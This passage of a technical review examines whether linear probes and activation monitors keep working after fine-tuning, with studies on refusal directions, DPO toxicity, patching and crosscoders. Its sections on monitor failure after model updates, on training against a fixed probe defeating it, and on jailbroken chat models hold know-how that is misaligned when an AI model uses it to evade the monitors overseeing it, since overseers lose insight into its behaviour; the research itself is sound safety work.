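For the distilled 32B model, the successor's own probe has an AUC of 0.958, and Φ⁻¹(0.958) is 1.73. Multiplying by cos 30.5°, or 0.862, gives 1.49, so the predicted AUC for the transferred probe is Φ(1.49), or 0.93. The transferred probe's observed AUC was 0.942. Since Φ⁻¹(0.942) is 1.57, it kept 1.57/1.73, or about 91%, of the separation.

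Tsatsos reports a share of 95% for the same model. The paper computes a share for each test group and then averages the shares, whereas the 91% figure averages the AUCs first and then converts them to separations. The order matters because the conversion is not linear. Suppose there were only two groups. In one, both probes score 0.99. In the other, the successor's own probe scores 0.90 and the transferred probe 0.87. The shares are 100% and 88%, which average to 94%. The average AUCs are 0.945 and 0.930, which give a share of 92%. Neither the 91% nor the 95% is precise, since the paper's interval for the 32B model is plus or minus 11 percentage points, wide enough to include the 86% predicted from the angle.

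The share kept was higher than cos θ for all four distilled models (98%, 88%, 92% and 95%, compared with 82% to 86% for cos θ). It was higher for two chat models and lower for two. Tsatsos treats the result for the distilled models as exploratory because the p-value of 0.035 is based on only four numbers. Part of the rotation may have been at right angles to the probe's weights.

An unchanged AUC after a 30-degree turn is less surprising than it looks, because the cosine predicts a loss relative to the successor's own probe, and in all eight cases that probe scored higher than the base model's probe did on the base model. For the distilled 32B model, the predicted AUC was 0.93, the same as the base model's original score, so the rotation gave no reason to expect a drop. The surprising result is the distilled Math-7B model, where the cosine predicted a fall from 0.878 to 0.83 but the probe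 scored 0.875.

The prediction also assumes that the probe lies along the concept direction. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, point out that the best linear readout is instead the difference of means corrected for the within-class covariance. Without the assumption of round clouds, the separation that a transferred probe achieves is

d'(transferred) = w·Δ/√(wᵀΣw)

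where Δ is the difference between the successor's class means and Σ is its within-class covariance matrix. The angle between the two models' concept directions doesn't appear in this formula. What matters is the gap along w and the spread along w.

### Angles depend on the units

Rescaling a coordinate can change the angle between two directions. For example, the directions (10, 1) and (10, 2) are less than 6 degrees apart, but dividing the first coordinate by 10 turns them into (1, 1) and (1, 2), which are 18 degrees apart. The first coordinate dominated the original angle because its values were large. A probe's scores don't have this problem, because dividing a coordinate by 10 and multiplying its weight by 10 leaves every score unchanged.

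This is why Tsatsos rescales activations before comparing directions. Without scaling, the cosines for the distilled Math-7B model ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 (51 to 8 degrees), depending on which prompts were in the training set. With both models scaled by the base model's standard deviations, the average cosine was 0.82, with an interval of less than 0.01 either way. Scaling each model by its own standard deviations gave nearly the same result.

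Tsatsos compared how far the direction for harmful requests turned with how far 38 control directions turned. Of these controls, 35 came from every way of dividing the eight prompt groups into two sets of four. The other three came from surface features of the prompt: its opening word, capital letters and length. The harm direction turned slightly further than all 35 group directions in three of the distilled models and slightly less far in the fourth, with margins of about 0.01 in cosine. The direction for prompt length turned more than the harm direction in every family. So there is no sign that distillation affected the harm direction differently.

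### A shifted offset

Fine-tuning can also add the same vector v to every activation, which moves every score by w·v. The class means move together, so v cancels out of the concept direction, and the angle between the two models' concept directions is zero. A uniform shift like this leaves the AUC unchanged but puts the cut-off in the wrong place. With a d' of 2 and a cut-off halfway between the classes, a probe flags 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones. If every score rises by one standard deviation, it flags 98% and 50%.

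Something like this probably happened in Tsatsos's distilled models. At their default cut-off of zero, the four base probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful, and at most 3% of ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Applied to the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmful-sounding benign prompts, although their AUC on OR-Bench fell by at most 0.015. If only the benign prompts' scores had risen, AUC would have fallen much more, so the toxic prompts' scores must have risen too.

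The cut-off can fail on new prompts even when the model stays the same. Tsatsos also set it at the level that catches 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, and on OR-Bench that cut-off caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts. An auditor who reuses a probe should therefore expect to reset its cut-off for each successor model and each new kind of prompt.

### What a successful transfer supports

To the extent that a probe tracks vocabulary, its success on the other model shows only that both models respond to the same words. Wang and colleagues' probes depended heavily on phrasing, so this is a serious possibility.

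XSTest prompts are hard to classify by vocabulary alone. Tsatsos's best text-only classifier, which counts sequences of three to five characters, had an AUC of 0.728, compared with 0.679 for single words and 0.508 for prompt length. The base probes scored 0.878 to 0.931 and beat the character classifier on all eight test groups in all four families. Their advantage was much smaller on OR-Bench, where the text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's interval overlapped the text classifier's. This result and the false alarms on benign prompts suggest that the probes partly detect how harmful a request sounds.

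Successful transfer supports the fairly narrow claim that whatever the probe used to separate these prompts in the base model is still present along the same direction in the successor, and that the spread along that direction hasn't grown enough to hide it. The rest of the representation may have changed a great deal. Transfer also doesn't show whether this information affects the successor's responses. Tsatsos states that the study measured no model behaviour and ran no causal test.

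### Truthfulness, refusal and refused answers

Truthfulness probes transfer at least as well as harmfulness probes. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) computed concept directions from simple true and false statements, such as which country a city is in, and used them as probes on topics they left out. On Llama-3.1-8B's chat model, the base model's probe was between 2.3 percentage points less accurate and 3.8 points more accurate than the chat model's own probe. On a version with only supervised fine-tuning, the difference ranged from −0.4 to +2.2 points. Unlike AUC, accuracy depends on the cut-off, so these results also suggest that fine-tuning didn't shift the probe's scores much.

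It is less clear that the direction represents truth. Each prompt gave four worked examples before the model had to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE", and the probe used the activation at the last token before the answer. A direction that represents the word the model is about to produce would transfer just as well.

Du and colleagues report the opposite result for refusal. They computed each model's refusal direction as the difference between its average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. The base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of the fine-tuned models. They then tested transfer by steering, or changing activations along a direction while the model runs. Removing the chat model's own direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction left them at 95%. Adding the chat model's own direction made it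 refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%.

In the version with supervised fine-tuning only, adding the base model's direction raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 85%, but removing it didn't reduce refusals of harmful ones. The paper reasonably concludes that forward transfer is limited, though that description includes both a failure and a large partial success.

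This doesn't necessarily conflict with Tsatsos, who studied a direction that also separates harmful from harmless requests and found that it turned only 24 degrees between the same two Llama models. Du and colleagues picked the token position and layer where steering worked best, so the low similarity may partly reflect a different position or layer in each model. Tsatsos compared the models at the same layer, over the same tokens. Position mattered for Laubrock's authorship probes, which transferred between checkpoints with little loss at the tokens of the text but only partially at the position where the model forms its answer. More importantly, Du and colleagues never used the base model's refusal direction to classify prompts in the chat model. A direction can separate harmful from harmless requests in both models even if steering along it triggers refusal in only one.

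Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, studied answers that chat models refuse to give, such as the average IQ of people in an occupation. Many of these questions have no reliable true answer, so they used the models' own answers as labels. They gave base models the text "This document describes" followed by the name of a country, occupation, political figure or invented person. They trained linear regressions on the last token's activation to predict the number the base model gave when asked directly. To test transfer, they applied the regressions to the chat models' activations and compared the predictions with the answers the chat models gave under a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals.

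For many questions about countries and occupations, the base model's probe did about as well as a probe trained on the chat model. For political figures and invented people it was often much worse, though the chat model's own probes were often poor there too. Shrivastava and Holtzman summarize this by saying that probes "sometimes transfer". They measure success by Pearson correlation, which, like AUC, stays the same if every prediction shifts by the same amount.

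The failures are hard to interpret because the labels changed along with the model. If the base model and the jailbroken chat model give different numbers for the same occupation, a probe trained on the base model's answers will predict the chat model's answers badly, even if fine-tuning left the activations unchanged. Comparing the two models' answers would help distinguish a change in answers from a change in activations.

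Shrivastava and Holtzman also argue that the chat models use the information. They asked the models for thousands of pairwise comparisons, such as which of two countries has more income inequality, and turned the answers into a ranking. For two attributes of occupations in gemma-2-9b-it, the ranking had a correlation above 0.7 with the probe's predictions. This shows that the probe tracks something related to the answers, but not that the model relied on the probed direction to produce them.

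### When transfer fails

Tsatsos's results may be optimistic. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and applied them unchanged after twelve kinds of update. Updates that only stored the weights at lower precision rarely harmed the probes' performance. After updates with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that learns a small addition to the weights, 43% of the probes lost at least 0.05 AUC, and about 14% ended up below 0.70.

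How much the probes degraded depended on the concept. Across all the updates, 57% of probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 AUC, compared with 36% for harmful requests in the WildGuardMix dataset and 8% for XSTest. Tsatsos trained on XSTest, the most stable of the four tasks in Duan's study.

Part of that contrast comes from the scale of the AUC. The median XSTest probe started at 0.993, where a loss of 0.05 removes about 35% of the class separation d'. The median probe for personal information started at 0.848, where the same loss removes only about 19%. Converted in this way, the median changes in AUC still show a smaller loss of separation for XSTest (around 8%) than for personal information (31%), but the gap is smaller than a comparison of 8% with 57% suggests.

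The amount of training doesn't explain the difference between the studies. DeepSeek's distillation used 800,000 samples and barely affected Tsatsos's probes, while small LoRA updates made many of Duan's probes fail. Duan also probed the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, whereas Tsatsos averaged over eight tokens of raw text. No experiment has yet varied these choices one at a time.

A failed transfer shows that the old direction separates the classes less well than before. Duan's refitted probes recovered most of the lost performance, so fine-tuning had usually moved the information rather than removed it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that training against a fixed probe can also make that probe fail while a freshly trained one still separates the classes. There is evidence of a loss only if a refitted probe fails too, and then only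 of information that a linear classifier could have recovered.

### Transfer through a fitted map

Between reusing a probe unchanged and refitting it with new labels, there is a third option. Run both models on ordinary unlabelled text and use linear regression to find a matrix M and an offset c that predict the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's:

x(base) ≈ M·x(tuned) + c

Substituting this into the old probe gives

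w·(M·x + c) + b = (Mᵀw)·x + (w·c + b)

so the new weights are Mᵀw and the new offset is w·c + b. If fine-tuning rotated, stretched or shifted all the activations in a consistent way, the map undoes it. Suppose a probe fails when applied unchanged but works through the map. Then the concept moved along with a general linear rearrangement of the activations, and the researcher has learned this without labelling any prompts. In Duan's study, realigning activations without labels repaired all 111 of the failed probes that needed repair in a targeted test.

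The method also works between models with different numbers of dimensions, where a probe cannot be applied unchanged. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, mapped activations from Pythia-160m into the space of the smaller Pythia-70m. Averaged over eight datasets, a probe trained on the smaller model was then about as accurate on the larger model as a probe trained on the larger model itself.

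Probes lose more performance when transferred between unrelated models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted maps between a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model on neutral sentences, then used them to transfer probes for truthfulness and sentiment. The probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's AUC above the chance level of 0.5. By the same measure, Tsatsos's unchanged probes kept 92% to 98% on the eight successors. This is only a rough comparison because the concepts and datasets differ, but it fits the idea that fine-tuning leaves a model much closer to its base than to a model from another developer.

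A map between two models can transfer one concept's probe well and another's poorly. Lee and Kondor transferred eleven probes from Qwen2.5-7B to Mistral-7B. The sentiment probe scored an AUC of 0.975 on Qwen and 0.972 on Mistral, but the jailbreak probe fell from 0.974 to 0.669. To warn users of such failures, they propose checking how much of a new probe's direction lies within the span of the probes used to build the map. In another test, they used eight probes and tried to transfer a ninth, for privacy violations, which had only 1.4% of its direction within the span of the other eight. A map between the full activations still gave the ninth probe an AUC of 0.93 on Mistral, while a map restricted to the span gave 0.68.

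Lee and Kondor regard the 0.93 as a silent failure, because nothing available without labels would have justified trusting the probe. The probe did work, but their warning is fair for an auditor who has no labels. The jailbreak probe was one of the eleven used to build its map, so it would have passed the check, yet it still lost most of its accuracy above chance. In both cases, finding out whether the probe worked required running labelled prompts through the target model.

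## Interventions that test whether the represented information is used

A probe can separate harmful from harmless requests very well even if the model's answers don't depend on that information. Suppose an activation x has only two entries. The first averages 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, the second averages 0 for both, and each has a spread of 1 within a class. A probe will use the first entry, with a d' of 2 and an AUC of 0.92. Suppose also that the model refuses a request when r·x is high enough, where the readout r is the direction along which later layers take information from the activation. If r = (0, 1), refusals depend only on the second entry, which is unrelated to harm. The readout is then perpendicular to the probe's direction, and ranking requests by r·x gives an AUC of 0.5.

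More generally, if θ is the angle between the readout and the line joining the class averages, and both classes form round clouds, then

d'(answer) = cos θ · d'(probe)

This is Tsatsos's formula for a transferred probe, with the readout in place of the old probe. When the angle exceeds 90 degrees, the cosine is negative and the model refuses harmless requests more readily than harmful ones. If fine-tuning rotated r from 90 degrees to 0 by changing only the later layers, the AUC of the refusals would rise from 0.5 to 0.92, but the probes at this layer would not change.

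Refusals can also correlate with harmfulness when the readout ignores the harm entry. Suppose the second entry tracks alarming vocabulary and averages 0.5 for harmful requests and −0.5 for harmless ones. The model still refuses based on the second entry alone, but its refusals now separate the classes with a d' of 1. Because the refusals also correlate with the probe's scores, an intervention is needed to show that the first entry doesn't affect them.

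### Removing or adding a direction

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed erasing a property from a model's activations and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. For example, they erased part-of-speech information from BERT's activations and measured the effect on its word predictions. They found that high probing accuracy for a property doesn't mean the model uses that property for its main task.

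For a direction u of length 1, erasing means replacing x with

x − (u·x)u

which sets the score along u to zero for every input. Other directions may carry the same property, so researchers can fit a new probe to what is left, remove its direction too, and repeat until new probes do no better than chance.

Removal can damage correlated features. In the example with alarming vocabulary, the class averages differ by (2, 1), so the probe's direction includes part of the vocabulary entry. Removing that direction makes the two class averages identical, and the AUC of the refusals falls from 0.76 to 0.5. This drop comes entirely from the damage to the vocabulary entry, but it could be mistaken for evidence that the model was using the harm entry. Removing only the harm entry would not have changed the refusals. Every further round of removal risks more damage, so a fair control removes the same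 number of random directions. An unchanged answer isn't conclusive either, because later layers may recover the property from other tokens.

Steering has the same problem. Adding (2, 1) to an activation raises r·x by 1, entirely through vocabulary. Steering can also work along a direction that plays no part in normal processing. Suppose a third entry is zero on every ordinary prompt, but the readout would respond if it changed. The direction (1, 0, 1) separates harmful from harmless requests because of its first entry, and steering along it changes refusals because of its third. Neither entry affects refusals on ordinary prompts. Laubrock cites work by Makelov, Lange and Nanda on this kind of false positive.

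Laubrock also points out that steering is nearly circular at the position where the model forms its answer. Suppose the answer score is roughly r·x + c, where x is the activation, and the average activations of the two classes differ by Δ. Then their average scores differ by about r·Δ. Adding Δ to an activation also changes its score by about r·Δ, so steering mostly reproduces the difference already seen in the answers. Over 25 combinations of model, dataset and layer, the difference in average scores and the change from steering had a correlation of 0.91.

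### Exchanging activations or layers between models

Removal and steering test one model at a time. Patching activations from one model into another takes three steps:

1. Run the donor model on a prompt and store its residual stream after some layer.
2. Run the recipient on the same prompt up to that layer.
3. Overwrite the recipient's activations at chosen tokens with the donor's, and let its remaining layers finish the answer.

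A patch can replace the whole activation, one direction, or a few latents of a learned dictionary. If the unpatched recipient has a d' of 0, the donor has 2, and the patched recipient has 1.5, the patch has transferred 75% of the difference.

Patching shows where models differ at a given layer, which may not be where the difference arose. In a transformer, each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so information about a text reaches the answer through the tokens after it. Patching those later tokens halfway up the network also transfers the information they received from the text in lower layers. If patching the text itself at that layer has no effect, the text may still have mattered, because the later tokens already contain information from the recipient model's representation of it.

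Model stitching takes the lower layers from one model and the upper layers from the other. It gives the same result as patching every token at the layer where the two parts meet, so agreement between the two methods isn't independent confirmation. Both can create states that neither model would produce by itself. A hybrid that behaves more extremely than either original model is a warning sign of this.

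### What DPO changes about toxicity

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used a probe to study how DPO makes GPT-2 medium, a small 24-layer model, less toxic. They trained the probe on the last layer's residual stream, averaged over all tokens, for 561,808 online comments, and it was 94% accurate. They then subtracted a multiple of the probe's weight vector from the last layer as the model generated text. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, this lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245, compared with 0.208 for DPO.

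This is weaker evidence than it looks that the model itself uses information about toxicity. The model computes its next-token scores from the last layer, and the tokens that the probe's direction promotes most are mainly swear words and insults, so subtracting that direction is a lot like penalising those words. Lee and colleagues also used the probe to push GPT-2 towards toxic text, which became the rejected half of the 24,576 answer pairs in their training data, so DPO trained the model away from text that the probe had helped produce.

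Lee and colleagues' main finding is that DPO bypasses toxic neurons in the feed-forward part of each layer without removing them. A neuron has a key vector k and a value vector v, and it adds m·v to the residual stream, where its activation m depends on k·x. They looked for neurons whose value vectors point along the toxicity probe, and found that many of them promote insults. DPO left these vectors almost unchanged, with cosine similarities above 0.99, but the neurons became less active because many small weight changes in earlier layers had shifted the residual stream so that it matched their keys less well.

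To check this, the study multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons in the DPO model by ten, and toxicity rose back to 0.458. The study explains this as enlarging the region of activation space in which those neurons fire. But it defines that region by whether the neuron's activation is above zero, leaving out the bias term. Multiplying k by ten doesn't change the sign of k·x, so the region stays the same and the neurons fire more strongly where they already fired. The result shows that these neurons can still produce toxic text, but not that DPO reduced toxicity by suppressing them. On its own, the study supports the claim that the two models' activations differ, and only suggests that this difference causes the new behaviour.

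Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested the causal claim by patching in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* They used GPT-2 medium and three newer models, setting the toxic neurons in each original model to their average activation after DPO and changing nothing else. The table shows the resulting toxicity scores, which come from a different classifier than the one Lee and colleagues used.

| Model | Original | DPO | 256 most toxic neurons patched | All four neuron groups patched |
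|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The 256 most toxic neurons account for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The four groups in the last column produce most of that effect or exceed it, but they contain 52% to 58% of all neurons. Yang and colleagues sort neurons by whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity, and by whether the activation was positive or negative before DPO. These combinations cover essentially every neuron, so the four groups together are all the neurons whose contribution along the toxicity direction fell. The patch leaves out the neurons whose contribution rose, so it isn't surprising that it overshoots DPO in two of the models. It also did some damage in GPT-2, where a measure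 of overlap with real Wikipedia text fell from 0.193 to 0.170, while DPO left it at 0.195.

Still, the patching supports the claim that small shifts in activation across a very large number of neurons cause the lower toxicity. Neither study trained a control model on preference pairs unrelated to toxicity, so they don't establish which part of the data was responsible.

### Entity tracking after training on arithmetic

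Fine-tuning can also improve an ability that the training data doesn't seem to cover. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested models on prompts that list the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F") and then ask what one of them contains. Llama-7B was right 66% of the time. Vicuna-7B, a version fine-tuned on user conversations, got 67%. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, one with LoRA and the other by updating all the weights, got 82%.

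Prakash and colleagues first looked for the parts of Llama-7B that do this task. They replaced the signals between pairs of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, with signals from a scrambled prompt. They kept the heads whose replacement most reduced the probability of the right answer, which left a circuit of 72 heads. When they replaced the output of all the heads outside this circuit with its average, the model still got 66% of answers right. When they kept random sets of 72 heads instead, it got almost none right.

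The same 72 heads scored 65% in Vicuna and 73% and 72% in the arithmetic models. The last two scores are higher than the whole base model's but lower than the 82% that the full arithmetic models reached. When Prakash and colleagues searched those models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained most of the original 72. The conclusion in their title is fair, though fine-tuning also seems to have added many more heads to the circuit.

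Prakash and colleagues then patched activations from the fine-tuned models' circuit into Llama-7B, which improved its answers. They trace the gain mainly to better information about the position of the correct object in the prompt. This supports the claim that the changed activations cause the better answers. There is also some evidence that the fine-tuning data matters, because both models trained on arithmetic improved, while Vicuna, trained on conversations, hardly did. But conversations and arithmetic differ in many ways, so Vicuna isn't a matched control.

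### German authorship judgments

Laubrock applied these interventions to six families of open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters: Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Apertus 1.5 and two sizes of Gemma 3. Each model judged whether German texts came from a human or an AI. The texts were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 segments of local newspaper articles and 238 summaries of textbook chapters. The human texts are private, confidential or under copyright, so Laubrock can't share them and other researchers can't rerun this part of the study.

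For each text, Laubrock subtracted the log-probability of the answer "human" from that of "AI", then calculated d' from how well this score ranked the texts. The score shows which answer a model leans towards, even if it gives the same answer almost every time. In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, so many of these results concern shifts in the score that didn't change the answer.

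The information was easy to decode. Two thirds of the way through the network, probes had a median d' of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the summaries. Classifiers that only count words and word pairs did about as well or better, so separating the texts didn't require a deep understanding of authorship. But the models' answers made little use of these cues. After post-training, Qwen3 had a d' of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, meaning its answers leaned towards "AI" more strongly for human texts than for AI texts.

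Across the six families, post-training lowered the d' of the answers by an average of 0.34 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). Averaged over three prompt wordings, the drop was 0.29. Individual results were much less stable, and d' fell under all three wordings in only 8 of the 18 model-corpus combinations.

Probes at the tokens of the text changed far less. Averaged across models, moving a probe between the base and post-trained versions lowered its d' by at most 0.15 at any depth. The loss was small partly because most probes on the summaries and newspaper segments already had the highest d' that the number of texts allows. The chats are a better test, and the largest loss for any model there was 0.16. Laubrock standardised each model's activations separately, so this test is easier to pass than Tsatsos's, which kept the base model's standardisation.

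At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, transferred probes lost an average of 0.7 to 1.9 d' in the upper third of the network. Refitted probes also got worse in four of the six families on at least one corpus, by as much as 0.90 d'. In those models, post-training had moved the information and made some of it harder for any linear probe to decode.

Laubrock then patched activations between the base and SFT versions of Apertus and OLMo 2, using the textbook summaries. SFT had lowered the answers' d' from 0.43 to −0.04 in Apertus and from −0.12 to −0.50 in OLMo 2. At layer 16 of 32, swapping the activations for the text made almost no difference, but swapping those after the text, at the question and the answer cue, transferred the whole effect. Patching the base models' activations into the SFT models at these later positions raised d' to 0.41 in Apertus and 0.04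 in OLMo 2, and the reverse patch lowered the base models' d' to −0.42 and −0.61.

At the lower layers, the two models gave different results. In Apertus, patching the SFT model's text activations into the base model transferred 22% to 46% of the difference at layers 2 to 12. Fine-tuning had therefore changed the representation of the text in a way that affected the answers, even though the authorship probes at these tokens transferred well. In OLMo 2, patching the text activations transferred none of the difference at any layer, but patching the instruction before the text transferred 34% to 48% at layers 6 to 10. From layer 14 onwards, patching the tokens after the text transferred the difference in both models.

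Stitching suggested that the effect of SFT depends on the early layers. When the first 8 layers of Apertus came from the base model and the rest from the SFT model, d' was 0.59. With the halves swapped, it was −0.50. Both values lie outside the range of the two parent models, a problem Laubrock found in 6 of 18 hybrids for Apertus and 4 of 18 for OLMo 2. As a control, Laubrock tested stitching on factual statements, which the same models judged about equally well before and after SFT. Nearly all of those hybrids stayed within or close to their parents' range. But the factual judgments were far from chance, so a small disturbance was less likely to reorder the texts. The control therefore doesn't settle whether stitching itself distorted the authorship results. On the chats, using early layers from the base model removed the effect of SFT, but using early layers from the SFT model didn't produce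 it.

For authorship, the patching supports the claim that changed activations cause the changed answers, though only in two models. Probes alone could not have located that effect, and probes at the text tokens would have missed the contribution of Apertus's lower layers.

### Negated statements

Laubrock repeated the analysis on a public set of 748 pairs of true and false statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Post-training had the opposite effect on these. In the table, 4.54 is the highest d' measurable with this many pairs.

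| Model | Probe, base | Probe, post-trained | Answers, base | Answers, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.31 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 4.34 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus contained all the information a probe needed but still answered poorly. The Gemma models look similar, but their figures are less reliable because their base versions put less than a third of their probability on the two answer words. Qwen3 and OLMo 3 had no such problem to repair.

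A second kind of probe suggests what went wrong. Laubrock trained it on plain statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and applied it to the negated ones. In the base models, its d' was −1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus, because it was tracking whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the "not". After SFT, the same procedure gave 0.69 and 3.05, so the representation at the answer position had changed. The probes in the table could not show this change because their scores were already at the maximum.

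Patching located much of OLMo 2's change in the statement itself. The table below shows how much of the SFT model's improvement carried over when its activations were patched into the base model.

| Activations patched into base OLMo 2 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 14 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens of the statement | 22% | 82% | 67% | 33% |
| Tokens after the statement | 36% | 37% | 52% | 97% |

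The shares don't have to add up to 100%, because both sets of tokens can carry the same information. At layer 12, the statement's activations alone repaired most of the base model's answers. Every later layer was still the base model's, so those layers could use a good representation of negation when they received one. The result was much the same when the statement came before the question, so the SFT model wasn't encoding the statement differently just because it had already processed the question.

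Apertus showed the pattern named in Laubrock's title, *Represented but misread*. Activations on the statement transferred at most 23% of the improvement, while those after it transferred 96% by layer 10. The Gemma models were in between. Statement activations transferred up to 45% of the improvement in the larger model and only 19% in the smaller one, but putting the base model's statement activations into the post-trained version of the smaller model cut d' from 3.42 to 0.09.

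Stitching traced the improvement mostly to layers 9 to 16 of OLMo 2 and Apertus, later than for authorship. Together with the patching results, this supports the claim that the changed activations cause the better answers. It also shows that the relevant change can be in how the model represents the statement as well as in how it uses that representation at later tokens.

### A training study with controls

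To see why post-training helped one judgment and hurt the other, Laubrock searched the 939,344 conversations in OLMo 2's SFT data. The search found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true or false, and none to judge whether a text came from an AI. This difference fits the results, but it doesn't show that the true-or-false examples caused the improvement.

The matched fine-tunes mentioned earlier test the effect of training data directly. Laubrock trained the OLMo 2 base model with LoRA on 20,000 ordinary conversations and, in four of the five conditions, added 1,994 judgments of news texts. Each of these four conditions used a different type of judgment: correct authorship labels, labels that called the more formal texts AI-written regardless of their source, random authorship labels, or answers to an unrelated question about the text's topic. Laubrock ran each condition with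 three random seeds. Any difference between conditions therefore has a known source, as with a behaviour that researchers plant on purpose. The table shows the d' of the answers.

| Test texts | Nothing added | Correct labels | Formality labels | Random labels | Topic question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New news texts | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
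| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Practice at answering questions about texts doesn't explain the gains from the correct labels, because the random labels and the topic question gave similar practice without comparable gains.

Laubrock attributes the reversal on the chats to the model having learned to use cues that work for news but point the wrong way for chats. To test this, Laubrock trained a probe on news texts in the base model and applied it to the chats, where it had a d' of −0.44. If the explanation is right, the probe should predict which way the fine-tuned model's answer leans for each message. The probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the model's answers when the model was fine-tuned on correct labels, and 0.04 when it was fine-tuned on random ones. Classifiers that used only counts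 of words or letter sequences in the news texts also predicted the answers, but less well (0.32 and 0.43). The fine-tuned model seems to have learned to use a representation of news authorship that the base model already had.

The probes at the tokens of the texts hardly changed, but at the last token they transferred less well between the base and fine-tuned models, even with random labels. On the newspaper segments, transfer between the models lowered d' in the upper layers by 0.86 with random labels, 0.22 with nothing added and 2.09 with correct labels. Random labels therefore changed the representation at the answer position substantially but had little effect on the answers.

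This experiment supports the claim that the data caused the change, because the conditions differ only in the added judgments. It doesn't explain why the official SFT of OLMo 2 made the model's authorship judgments worse. The condition without added judgments used about 2% of the official conversations and left the answers close to the base model's, so it didn't reproduce the decline that Laubrock set out to explain.

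## Crosscoders and other learned dictionaries

Most of the experiments so far began with a concept chosen in advance, such as harm, toxicity or authorship. A developer who doesn't know what fine-tuning changed can instead train a crosscoder, look through the latents that differ between the two models and try to work out what they respond to.

### The encoder, the two decoders and the loss

For each token, a crosscoder receives both models' activations at the same layer, x(base) and x(tuned). Its encoder computes the shared value of each latent j:

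f_j = max(0, e_j(base)·x(base) + e_j(tuned)·x(tuned) + b_j)

The two decoders then reconstruct the activations:

x̂(base) = Σ f_j·d_j(base) + c(base)

x̂(tuned) = Σ f_j·d_j(tuned) + c(tuned)

Training adjusts the encoder vectors e, the decoder vectors d and the offsets b and c to minimise

|x(base) − x̂(base)|² + |x(tuned) − x̂(tuned)|² + λ·Σ f_j·(|d_j(base)| + |d_j(tuned)|)

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third is an L1 sparsity penalty, which keeps most latents at zero on any given token, and λ sets its strength. The penalty multiplies each latent's value by the lengths of its decoder vectors. Otherwise, training could halve the penalty without changing the reconstructions by halving every value and doubling every vector.

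Lindsey and colleagues add the two lengths together. An alternative is to treat the two vectors as a single long one, with joint length √(|d(base)|² + |d(tuned)|²). The choice matters for weak features. If a latent's decoder vector has length 1 for the fine-tuned model and 0.1 for the base model, setting the shorter vector to zero lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1, but it lowers the joint length only from 1.005 to 1. Adding the lengths therefore pushes short vectors all the way to zero. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025), report that using the joint length doesn't produce latents exclusive to one model.

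To sort the latents, researchers compare the lengths of the two decoder vectors:

norm ratio = ½·(1 + (|d(tuned)| − |d(base)|)/max(|d(tuned)|, |d(base)|))

The ratio is 0 if only the base model's vector is nonzero, 0.5 if both vectors are equally long, and 1 if only the fine-tuned model's vector is nonzero. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) classifies latents as base-only up to 0.1, shared between 0.4 and 0.6, and fine-tuned-only (or chat-only, for a chat model) from 0.9. So in a shared latent the shorter vector is at least 80% as long as the longer one, and in an exclusive latent it is at most 20% as long. Latents between these ranges belong to no group, so the groups would leave out a feature that fine-tuning made 50% stronger.

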